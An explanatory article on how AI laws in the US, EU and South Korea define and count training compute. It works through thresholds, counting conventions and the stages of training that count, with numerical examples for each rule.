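# How laws define and count the compute used to train AI models

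## What training compute is and which laws count it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since 2023, authorities in the United States, the European Union and South Korea have used this number to decide which models to regulate. A developer whose model passes a fixed threshold may have to report it, publish safety documents or assess its risks, duties that mostly do not apply below the threshold. The thresholds run from 10^23 to 10^26 operations, so the highest is a thousand times the lowest.

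### Operations, counts and speeds

An operation here is a single calculation on two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Most operations in training are floating-point operations (FLOPs), in which the computer stores each number as a few digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation, so that the same small space can hold very large or very small values. The US laws also count integer operations, which are arithmetic on whole numbers.

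Training a language model takes so many operations because the total grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, and both are large. Parameters (also called weights) are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces, each about the size of a short word, into which the developer cuts the training text. For every token, the computer makes a forward pass, which predicts the next token, and a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change to improve that prediction. In the most common kind of model, the two passes together take about six operations per parameter per token. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben,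 Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates that pre-training Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's 10^25 threshold for the most capable models and below the 10^26 threshold that the US states use.

The speed of a chip or a cluster of chips is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). A count of operations is instead a total, like the distance a car has travelled. Nvidia's H100, a widely used training chip, has a theoretical peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s. At half that peak, a single H100 would need about 6,400 years to perform 10^26 operations, so developers run thousands of chips side by side.

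President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set thresholds for both total operations and operations per second (Federal Register, 2023). It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and, separately, computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that capacity would reach the model threshold in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, at full theoretical speed, and in about 23 days at half speed.

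A total number of operations is easy to confuse with a rate per second, partly because the abbreviations are so similar. "FLOPs" with a small s is usually the plural of FLOP, while "FLOPS" in capitals usually means operations per second, and many writers use them interchangeably. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a law firm's note for clients, gives the EU definition of training compute as a cumulative number of "floating point operations per second (FLOPs)", but the Commission's definition does not include "per second". If the rule were applied as WilmerHale words it, it would cover nobody, because reaching 10^25 FLOP/s would take roughly ten billion H100s.

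Official wording doesn't reliably distinguish training compute from hardware capacity. The 2023 order used "computing power" for both the number of operations used to train a model and the capacity of a cluster, and New York's statute still uses the phrase for the number of operations. The safest check is to look for a unit of time, because a figure given per second describes machines rather than a model.

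Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025), a secondary source, wrongly describes 10^25 FLOP as the amount typical for a model with one billion parameters. The Commission gave that explanation for 10^23 FLOP, a hundred times less.

### The stages of making a model

Developers do not make a model in one run, and the stages use computation of different kinds:

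- In experiments, the developer trains small models to compare designs; an ablation is an experiment that tests what one design choice contributes.
- Pre-training, the large first run that gives the model its general abilities, consists of forward and backward passes over a very large body of data, often trillions of tokens.
- To generate synthetic data, the developer has an existing model write training material, which takes forward passes only.
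- Fine-tuning repeats the forward and backward passes of pre-training on a much smaller set of chosen examples.
- In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts at a task (forward passes), a scoring method rates them, and backward passes then adjust the parameters towards the better attempts.
- Evaluation runs the model on test questions, again with forward passes only, and leaves the parameters as they were.

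Pre-training has historically used most of the training compute. For Llama 3 405B, Erben and colleagues estimated, in what they call an educated guess, that supervised fine-tuning used about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, around 1% of the pre-training figure. Even that is more than three times the EU's lower threshold of 10^23. Pre-training's share has been falling, though. They cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training, which covers everything after pre-training, and they say they probably would not have predicted this a year earlier.

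Reinforcement learning can also use far more compute to generate attempts than to learn from them. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learned by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose one move and about 10^11, several hundred times less, to train on that move. Counting only the compute used to update the parameters would have missed nearly all of the total. Including data generation or experiments can thus change a total greatly, and the laws differ on whether to count them.

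### Why lawmakers chose compute

Training compute is useful to a regulator who wants to act before a model is released, because developers can estimate it before training begins. Large training runs are expensive, so developers reserve the chips in advance and know roughly how long the run will last. Test scores are available only once there is a model to test. The European Commission relies on this advance planning when it asks providers to estimate their total compute before the large pre-training run begins.

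Models trained with more compute also tend to be more capable. Erben and colleagues reproduce a chart of 231 language models in which those with larger training runs predict the next token better. The link is weaker for the abilities a safety official would care about. They say compute correlates only weakly with scores averaged over many tasks and poorly predicts performance on any single task. They still judge it the best measure available before deployment.

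Compute also has practical advantages as a measure. It tracks cost, so a high threshold covers the richest developers and exempts small firms. An outside party such as a cloud provider may be able to check how much hardware a customer used without seeing the model's design. The Commission adds that compute combines model size and the amount of data in one figure, so a law doesn't need a separate threshold for each. Even Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at the firm Cravath who criticize the measure in *Beyond FLOPs*, accept that a qualitative test with many parts would leave developers too unsure of their legal position.

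The main objection to counting operations is that the count measures the effort put into training, not how dangerous the model is. The Commission itself calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". Better data, more efficient designs and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn argue that a fixed threshold will therefore miss some risky models and catch some harmless ones.

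### Which rules apply in December 2026

Most US federal rules on training compute are gone. President Trump rescinded the 2023 order on 20 January 2025. The Commerce Department's September 2024 proposal to turn the order's reporting duties into a lasting regulation had not become a final rule by then. The diffusion rule, a January 2025 export control that covered the weights of some models, lasted only months before the department announced its withdrawal.

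Federal policy has since moved to a different test. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 calls for a classified benchmarking process to identify models by their cyber capabilities, followed by a voluntary review. The Treasury Department's rule on US investment in Chinese technology companies has compute thresholds and did take effect, but it governs investors rather than developers.

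US states have done much of the legislating. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as the large ones it targeted. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same figure of 10^26 to define a frontier model.

Older descriptions of New York's RAISE Act are now wrong. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe a definition that also required a compute cost above $100 million and covered certain distilled models. The governor signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The text now published by the New York State Senate sets the frontier model threshold at more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the state's registration portal is already open, according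 to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The law takes effect on the same day as New York's, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the duties to keep a safety framework and undergo audits begin a year later. All three states apply their heaviest duties only to developers that pass the compute threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

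Two pending efforts could change this. On 18 November 2026, Newsom proposed mandatory outside oversight and an emergency power to shut AI systems down, but the proposal is not law (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). In Washington, attempts to override state AI laws had produced an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement by late November, but no statute (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*). A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, is still under negotiation.

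The EU's 10^25 threshold is in the AI Act itself, while its 10^23 threshold comes from Commission guidelines. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on them. The duties attached to both thresholds have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and its compute figure is in a decree under the Act.

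| Rule | Threshold (operations) | What it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Reports to the federal government on training, security and safety tests | Rescinded 20 January 2025 |
| Commerce reporting proposal (2024) | 10^26 | Regular reports on large training runs | Not in force; no final rule before the order's rescission |
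| US Treasury investment rule | 10^23 for notification; 10^25 for prohibition (10^24 for biological data) | Notice of, or a ban on, certain US investments in Chinese AI companies | In effect since 2 January 2025 |
| Diffusion rule (2025) | 10^26 | Export licences for the weights of some models | Withdrawn |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26, with a test of training cost | Safety duties for developers | Vetoed September 2024 |
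| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports; a public safety framework from large developers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar duties, with registration of large developers | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits of large developers | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027, audits and frameworks from 2028 |
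| EU guidelines | 10^23, for models that generate language, or images or video from text | Treatment as a general-purpose AI model: documentation and copyright duties | Applied since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25, cumulative | Presumption of systemic risk: notification, evaluation, risk mitigation, cybersecurity | Applied since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
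| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26, cumulative, with further criteria | Risk assessment and other safety duties | In force since January 2026 |

A developer counting training compute first reads each rule to find out which operations and kinds of model it covers. The developer then determines whether a new version is a new model or more training of an old one, and where one training run stops and another starts. After settling these questions, the developer can decide which items go into the total, estimate each of them, and state how far off the estimate might be. The developer next checks when each duty arises, because some arise before training has finished. If a rule also sets a dollar figure or a cluster capacity, those need separate calculations. A developer who sells in several places then compares the results under each law, and repeats the work when a legislature or an agency changes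 a rule. An official can check the count by following the same steps in the same order, starting from the developer's records.

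## Which operations count: US federal rules of 2023 to 2025

No developer has to count operations under these federal rules today, but they are a useful starting point because almost every later law raises the questions that the federal drafters answered or missed. The federal texts also differed in what they counted operations for. President Biden's order counted the operations used to train a model, and the Commerce reporting proposal counted those in a training run. The diffusion rule counted the operations used to produce a set of weights, which sometimes included those used to train a different model.

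### The model test in Executive Order 14110

In section 4.2(a) of the order, Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". In section 4.2(b), he told the Secretary to define which models were large enough to report, and set an interim test. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", and any model trained "using primarily biological sequence data" with more than 10^23. A parallel test applied to computing clusters.

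The two paragraphs covered different sets of models. The Commerce Department's later proposal (Federal Register, 2024) repeated the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. Such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters, is trained on broad data, works in many contexts, and performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, or could easily be modified to do so. The interim test, by contrast, applied to "any model". Training a protein model with 3 billion parameters on 5.6 trillion tokens would take just over 10^23 operations (6 × 3 × 10^9 × 5.6 × 10^12), enough to pass the lower threshold. The model would still have too few parameters to be a dual-use foundation model, so whether its developer had to report depends on which paragraph controls.

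The drafters named integer operations, so a developer could not leave part of the training out of the count by moving it to whole-number arithmetic. They did not specify whether an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 32-bit one, or whether a multiplication followed by an addition is one operation or two. The second omission alone could halve or double a count, because training consists almost entirely of such pairs and chips commonly perform each pair as a single step.

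Biological sequence data means strings of letters that represent DNA, RNA or proteins. The order did not define how to measure "primarily". Suppose a developer trains a model with five passes over 100 billion tokens of protein sequences and one pass over 300 billion tokens of ordinary text. Sequences make up a quarter of the data set but 62.5% of the tokens processed in training (500 billion of 800 billion). The developer's threshold is 10^26 operations if "primarily" refers to the data set, and 10^23 if it refers to the tokens processed.

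Fine-tuned models are harder to classify because section 4.2(b) does not define where a model's training starts or stops, so its text supports two ways of counting. For example, a laboratory might take a general model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations and fine-tune it on DNA sequences with another 2 × 10^23. If the count includes the original training, about 0.4% of the operations involved biological data, and the model passes neither threshold. If the fine-tuned version is a new model whose training began with the fine-tuning, all of its training used biological data, and the number of operations was twice the lower threshold.

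The order also did not specify whether to count abandoned runs, small experiments or the operations used to generate synthetic data. It set no estimation method or margin of error. A developer whose estimate was 9.5 × 10^25 operations, plus or minus 10%, could not have told from the order whether to report.

### The Commerce reporting proposal

The Commerce Department began collecting information before it had drafted a regulation. On 26 January 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. The bureau relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the President demand information from industry to judge whether it can supply the national defence. In September 2024 the bureau proposed a permanent duty to report every quarter.

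The proposed rule would have required a company to notify the bureau of "any AI model training run" that used more than 10^26 "computational operations (e.g., integer or floating-point operations)". The bureau explained that it intended this duty for dual-use foundation models, but the requirement was not limited to them. The definition of a dual-use foundation model would have appeared only in the questions that the bureau sent after receiving a notification. The bureau left the 10^23 threshold for biological models out of the regulation and planned a separate survey for them.

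The proposal was clearer than the order about which stages of development count as training. The Federal Register text defines training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". The bureau's examples were unsupervised learning during pre-training and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers steer its later training. The definition therefore covered post-training. It probably didn't cover generating synthetic data in advance with another model, because no model learns during that step. There is a stronger case that the attempts a model generates during its own reinforcement learning are part of the process by which it learns.

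However, the bureau gave "training" and "training run" the same definition, which left open whether a developer should add the stages together. For example, a model might use 9 × 10^25 operations in pre-training and 2 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning. If the stages count as one run, they total 1.1 × 10^26 and the developer must report, but if they count as two, each is below the threshold. The order's wording fits the combined total better, because it referred to the model and not to a run.

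The bureau did set one convention, which is that a multiply-accumulate (D = A × B + C) counts as two operations. A developer that counted each multiply-accumulate as one operation and got 7.5 × 10^25 would have to double the figure to 1.5 × 10^26, which is over the threshold.

The reporting duty would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, to organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States. Each quarter they would have had to email the bureau about training runs above the threshold, including those planned for the next six months, and then answer its questions within 30 days. The questions would have covered the training, the security around it, who owned and held the weights, and the results of red-teaming, which is testing by people who try to make a model fail or misbehave. After a notification, a company with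 nothing new to report would have had to confirm that for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop.

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters, and that reporting would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. It also thought the model threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". The proposal was thus written for the next generation of models, which helps explain why it covered plans as well as finished runs.

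The proposal was still unfinished when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending the instruction that the bureau was carrying out. The bureau had cited as authority the Defense Production Act and an older executive order that delegates the Act's information-gathering powers to the Commerce Department, and the revocation left both in place. A later administration could probably run a similar survey without new legislation.

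### Export entry 4E091

In January 2025 the same bureau issued much fuller counting instructions, this time for export licensing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, added entry 4E091 to the list of goods and technologies that need an export licence. The entry covered the weights of an AI model trained with 10^26 or more "operations". In its explanation of the rule the bureau wrote "more than" 10^26, but the difference affects only a model trained with exactly 10^26 operations, and no estimate is precise enough to identify one.

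Under this rule, the count determined whether a company could send weights abroad. The bureau required a licence for exports to every destination and would normally refuse to grant one. An exception allowed exports to companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories, if they stored the weights under specified security measures outside the countries of greatest concern. Weights produced abroad also needed a licence if the developer had trained the model on chips under US export control.

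The bureau chose 10^26 operations as much for reasons of enforcement as of danger. It acknowledged that models below that level already had "concerning capabilities". But their weights were stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models, so controlling them would have achieved little. The government's technical experts expected the next generation, at 10^26, to make dangerous activities significantly easier. The bureau called compute a reasonable proxy for performance and said it would consider better measures as they became available.

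#### What an operation is

The technical notes to the entry define operations as the mathematical operations used for pre-training "and any subsequent training, such as fine-tuning", so the developer adds up the operations from all stages. The model with 9 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, whose status was unclear under the Commerce proposal, has a total of 1.1 × 10^26 and clearly exceeds this threshold.

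Under this note, the computation used to collect and curate training data does not count. A developer could run a large model over billions of web pages to pick out the good ones and leave all of that computation out of its count.

The bureau also worked through an example, which shows where the usual figure of six operations per parameter comes from:

1. A layer connects each of I inputs to each of O outputs. Every connection has one weight, so the layer has N = I × O parameters.
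2. In the forward pass, each weight multiplies one input and the layer adds the product to a running sum. That makes N multiply-accumulates, or 2N FLOP.
3. The backward pass takes twice as much. One set of N multiply-accumulates works out how the error depends on each weight, and another passes the error back to the layer before. Together they take 4N FLOP.
4. Each training example therefore takes 6N FLOP, and a data set of D examples takes 6ND.

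With 1,000 inputs and 500 outputs, N is 500,000. One training example takes 3 million FLOP, and a million examples take 3 × 10^12 FLOP. The formula doesn't strictly fit the bureau's example, which has only one layer and so no earlier layer to receive the error, but it is right for a layer inside a larger network.

Developers must count these operations "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations". It is unclear how this applies to a common way of saving memory, in which the computer discards intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculates them when the backward pass needs them. If it recalculates all of them, the chips perform about 8N operations per example instead of 6N. The wording suggests that developers should count only the 6N that the mathematics requires, but the same note defines operations as those "used for" training, which would seem to include the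 extra 2N. A run that counts as 8 × 10^25 operations under the first reading counts as about 1.07 × 10^26 under the second.

#### Operations inherited from another model

If more than 10% of the training operations involved unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer also had to count the operations it had used to generate that data. If the generating model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to count the operations it had used to train the generating model as well.

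Suppose a company trains a new model with 6 × 10^25 operations, and 20% of them involve unpublished text written by a closed model. Writing the text took 10^24 operations, and training the closed model took 5 × 10^25. The totals under the entry would be:

| Situation | What the developer counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Text and generating model both unpublished | Own training, generation, and training of the generating model | 1.11 × 10^26 |
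| Text unpublished, generating model's weights published | Own training and generation | 6.1 × 10^25 |
| Text published | Own training only | 6 × 10^25 |

Only the first case reaches the threshold. The note therefore made it harder for a company to train a large private model, distil it into a smaller one and report only the smaller one's operations. It also created a sharp jump in the count. The company in the example would count 6 × 10^25 operations at 9% and nearly twice as many at 11%. The percentage applies to operations rather than the size of the data set, so training on the same synthetic text several times raises it.

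The bureau anticipated some attempts to split data generation among models. Checkpoints (saved copies from different points in training) and fine-tuned variants count as the same generating model. If several unpublished models generated the data, the developer adds the training operations of only the largest. The rule is less clear when two unrelated models each supply 6% of the data. Neither passes 10% alone, but the sentence about several models seems to apply to their combined 12%. No operation counts twice, even if one early model helped to train two later ones that both supplied data.

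#### Open weights and models built on them

The entry did not cover published weights. The bureau knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations at the time. It also judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones, partly because developers of open models had used less compute and partly because developers of closed models had kept their improved methods private.

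A closed model derived from published weights was also exempt unless it met two conditions. Its total training, including the original model's, had to reach 10^26 operations, and the additional training had to exceed 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the training operations, whichever was higher. For example, if the original model took 8 × 10^25 operations, adding 2 × 10^25 would bring the total to 10^26, but the new model would still be exempt. The entry would apply if the additional training took 3 × 10^25.

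Under these conditions, the exemption mattered only when the original model had used at least 7.5 × 10^25 operations. Llama 3 405B used about 3.8 × 10^25 for pre-training, so a developer building on it would have had to add about 6.2 × 10^25 to reach the threshold, far more than the exemption allowed.

For larger originals, the text is unclear about what the 25% is a percentage of. If it is a percentage of the original model's operations, a developer could add 5 × 10^25 operations to an original that took 2 × 10^26. If it is a percentage of the finished model's total, the developer could add about 6.7 × 10^25. The bureau worded a condition for approved data-centre operators more carefully. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a plain-text copy in a database of AI laws, these operators could fine-tune a model already covered by the entry using up to 25% of the operations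 of "the original AI model".

According to a note in AGORA's copy, the entry also covered foreign-produced weights modified by fine-tuning or by quantization, which means storing each weight with fewer bits to make the model smaller and faster. Covering quantized weights makes sense for a test based on training, because quantizing a finished model does not reduce the number of operations that produced it.

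A further exemption would have raised the effective threshold as open models improved. It covered closed models trained with fewer operations than the estimated number needed to match the most capable open-weight model using the most efficient published methods. Capability was judged by a combination of widely used benchmarks. If the estimate came to 3 × 10^26, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would need no licence, although that is twice the threshold in the heading. The estimate was not supposed to fall when better algorithms appeared.

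This exemption addressed one objection to a fixed threshold, that it restricts models no more capable than those anyone can download, but it gave up much of the simplicity that makes a count attractive. A developer could total its own operations from its records, but the comparison figure required judgements about benchmarks and other developers' training methods. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore let exporters ask it to classify the model, or rely on any published guidance from the bureau or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department.

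#### Withdrawal

Developers never had to comply with most of this. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but the main compliance date was 15 May. That month the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials not to apply it. According to a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), the bureau planned to formalise the rescission in the Federal Register and issue a replacement later.

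An exporter that wants to know whether the text of 4E091 is still in the regulations, or what has replaced it, needs the published notice and cannot rely on the May 2025 announcement that the rule was being rescinded. In July 2026 the online Federal Register record for the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) linked to a planned action on the government's regulatory agenda, titled "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion".

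### Integer and floating-point arithmetic

The wording on number formats can determine whether a model exceeds a threshold. Computers can train a model partly in 8-bit integers, which take up less memory than 16-bit or 32-bit numbers and which many chips process faster. Suppose a developer trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations by the 6ND formula. The developer performs the forward pass in 8-bit integers and the backward pass in 16-bit floating-point numbers, so one third of the operations, 4 × 10^25, are integer operations and the other 8 × 10^25 are floating-point.

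| Text | Operations it covers | Count for this run |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | "integer or floating-point operations" | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Commerce reporting proposal | "computational operations", with integer and floating-point as examples | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Export entry 4E091 | "mathematical operations" | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| EU AI Act, Article 3(67) | operations "involving floating-point numbers" | 8 × 10^25, read literally |
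| Commission guidelines | all operations, counted equally whatever their precision | 1.2 × 10^26, if "all" includes integer operations |

The run passes 10^26 operations under all three US texts, but it would not if they counted only floating-point operations. The order's phrase is the plainest. The Commerce proposal's "e.g." leaves its list open, which would bring in unusual hardware that uses neither integers nor floating-point numbers. It also leaves room for argument about whether comparing two values, or moving one from place to place, is a computational operation. In entry 4E091, the bureau tied the count to the mathematics of training and gave an example "assuming floating point arithmetic", which implies that other arithmetic also counts.

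None of these texts gives an 8-bit operation less weight than a 16-bit one. The same bureau does so in its chip controls, where it calculates a chip's "total processing performance" by multiplying its operations per second by the length of each operation in bits. An 8-bit operation therefore counts half as much as a 16-bit one. With that weighting, the example run would equal exactly 10^26 16-bit operations, which is the threshold.

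In the EU, the example run is well above the 10^25 threshold on any reading. For a run one tenth the size, the result depends on which operations count. That run takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations, of which 8 × 10^24 are floating-point. Article 3(67) of the AI Act defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Taken literally, this definition excludes arithmetic between two integers, so the model stays below the threshold.

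The Commission guidelines point towards the higher figure, but they may not settle the matter. Precision is the number of bits used for each value, while integer and floating-point are different ways of representing a value with those bits. A rule that ignores precision counts an 8-bit floating-point operation the same as a 32-bit one. It is less clear whether the rule also counts an integer operation as a floating-point one, and the guidelines cannot change a definition in the Act.

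The definition itself would still make it difficult for a provider to exclude the integer operations. An operation that multiplies an integer weight by a floating-point input "involves" a floating-point number, so it counts. Article 3(67) also describes floating-point numbers as typically consisting of an integer scaled by an exponent. Some 8-bit formats that engineers call integer formats come close to that description, because they store a block of small integers with one shared power of two. The provider would have to show which format each part of the run used, a dispute it can avoid by counting every operation.

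## Testing a model against US state definitions of a frontier model

The states kept the 10^26 threshold after the federal government dropped it. Their definitions have differed mainly in what legislators added to it: a dollar figure, a separate limit for fine-tuning, a clause on distilled models, or a list of the training stages that count. California's legislature has passed two versions. Governor Newsom vetoed the earlier one, SB 1047, but its text shows what the later one left out.

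### SB 1047's cost test and fine-tuning limit

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* regulated "covered models". A new model qualified if its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model also qualified if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

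Spending $100 million on 10^26 operations works out at $1 per 10^18 operations, or about $1.78 for an hour on an H100 running at half its peak speed. At any lower price, the cost test, rather than the operation count, would have determined whether a new model qualified. At 50 cents per 10^18 operations, for example, a new model would have needed more than 2 × 10^26 operations. The fine-tuning thresholds work out at only 33 cents per 10^18 operations, so falling prices would have exempted new models sooner than fine-tuned ones. At 50 cents, a fine-tuned model would still have qualified at 3 × 10^25 operations.

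Legislators added the $10 million test late. It does not appear in the June 2024 version of the bill, which is summarised in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The committee's staff wrote that the bill affected only models costing over $100 million in computing power to train. That was true of new models, but a company could also have come under the bill as a developer by spending about $30 million, at a dollar per 10^18 operations, on fine-tuning someone else's covered model.

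The June version defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of a trained model "by exposing it to additional data". A copy fine-tuned with less computation than the limit remained a "covered model derivative", as did an unmodified copy or one with new tools attached. The limit thus distinguished adapting a covered model from what the bill called developing one.

This arrangement was unclear for a model that passed 10^26 operations in stages. Suppose a developer trained a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned it a year later with another 4 × 10^25. The fine-tuning limit would not apply, because the original was never a covered model. Whether the result qualified as a new model would depend on whether "trained using" referred to the total of 1.2 × 10^26 operations or only to the first run, which the definition did not specify.

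### Applying the SB 53 definition

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts, which reported in June 2025. SB 53 was an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, dropped the cost test and the separate fine-tuning limit. Late amendments narrowed SB 53 further by excluding foundation models below the compute threshold and raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

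The legal research site CounselStack reproduces the definitions now in force. A developer can apply them in five steps, which concern the kind of model, the operations, the stages of training, the developer and its revenue. Suppose a company trains a language model with 400 billion parameters on 35 trillion tokens. Pre-training takes 8.4 × 10^25 operations by the 6ND formula, and the company then uses another 2.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning.

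#### Is it a foundation model?

A frontier model must first be a foundation model, which means that its developer trained it on "a broad data set", designed it for "generality of output", and made it adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". The company's language model clearly meets all three conditions. A program that only plays Go is not a foundation model, no matter how many operations its training takes.

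Specialised models are harder to classify. A model trained on protein sequences probably falls outside the definition, because its data and outputs are each of one kind, even if it may help with many tasks in biology. Biden's order had a special threshold of 10^23 operations for such models. SB 53 has no equivalent, so a protein model could exceed 10^26 operations without becoming a frontier model in California. A coding model built on a general language model is a less clear case, because its training data are broad even if the developer intended it only for programming. The words "designed for" make the developer's intentions relevant, and an official would presumably look for evidence of them in product plans and marketing as well as in the training data.

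California's definition sets no minimum model size, so a small model trained on an enormous number of tokens can qualify. The federal order required a dual-use foundation model to have tens of billions of parameters.

#### How many operations did training take?

California's SB 53 sets its threshold at "greater than" 10^26 operations. It counts "integer or floating-point operations", the same words the federal order uses, so moving part of the training into 8-bit integers does not reduce the count. The law does not weight operations by precision, so a developer has no basis in the text for discounting lower-precision ones.

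SB 53 also does not say whether a multiply-accumulate counts as one operation or two. Counting it as one would halve the example's total from 1.09 × 10^26 to about 5.5 × 10^25. The text does not rule this out, but the position would be weak because the developers and officials who use the threshold normally apply the 6ND formula, which counts two, and a company would find it hard to show that it had chosen the lower count for any reason other than to avoid the law.

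#### Which stages count?

Under the statute, the total includes computing for "the original training run" and for any reinforcement learning, fine-tuning or "other material modifications" the developer later makes to an earlier foundation model. In the example, pre-training alone falls 16% short of the threshold, and the model exceeds it only because reinforcement learning also counts.

The same sentence resolves the case that SB 1047 handled badly. A model with 8 × 10^25 operations of original training and 4 × 10^25 of later fine-tuning by the same developer qualifies because its total is 1.2 × 10^26. A model can also cross the threshold after its release. If a developer starts with 7 × 10^25 operations and adds 2 × 10^25 in each yearly update, the total reaches 9 × 10^25 after the first update and 1.1 × 10^26 after the second. No single run reaches 10^26, so a developer that checks only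 its large runs would miss the change.

SB 53 does not define "material modifications". Continued pre-training on new data must surely be one, since otherwise a developer could split a large run in two and count only the first part. The law is less clear about who is responsible for the original training operations when a company modifies a model it did not train.

#### Who is a frontier developer, and which ones are large?

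A frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model or started training one. The definition also counts computing power that the person "intends to use", so the law can cover a company before it has used 10^26 operations.

A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. All revenue counts, including revenue unrelated to AI. An affiliate is anyone who, "directly or indirectly", controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. With $40 million in revenue last year, the company in the example would be a large frontier developer if it belonged to a retail group with $3 billion in revenue. It would not be one if it were independent and financed by investors who do not control it, even if it had spent $2 billion on training.

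SB 1047's cost test depended on how expensive a training run was, so a rich company could fall below the threshold by training cheaply. The revenue test concerns the company's ability to bear the heavier duties. Because it uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, a company's status can change on 1 January with no change in its models.

A frontier developer below the revenue figure must still publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report covers basic facts such as the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, and include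 summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments in their transparency reports.

### What SB 53 leaves to the developer

A company whose compute total is several times the threshold can end the test at this point. If the total is close to the threshold, what the definition leaves out matters more than how it is worded.

The definition does not mention synthetic data. Generating training text with an existing model is neither a training run nor a modification, which favours leaving it out. But the total "shall include" the listed stages, and drafters often use "include" to introduce examples rather than a complete list. An official could therefore argue that computing done solely to make training data is "for" the run. The argument for counting is much stronger for the attempts a model generates during its own reinforcement learning, because the statute lists reinforcement learning and those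 attempts are a necessary part of it. In the company's case, leaving out those attempts could remove most of the 2.5 × 10^25 operations and bring the model below the threshold.

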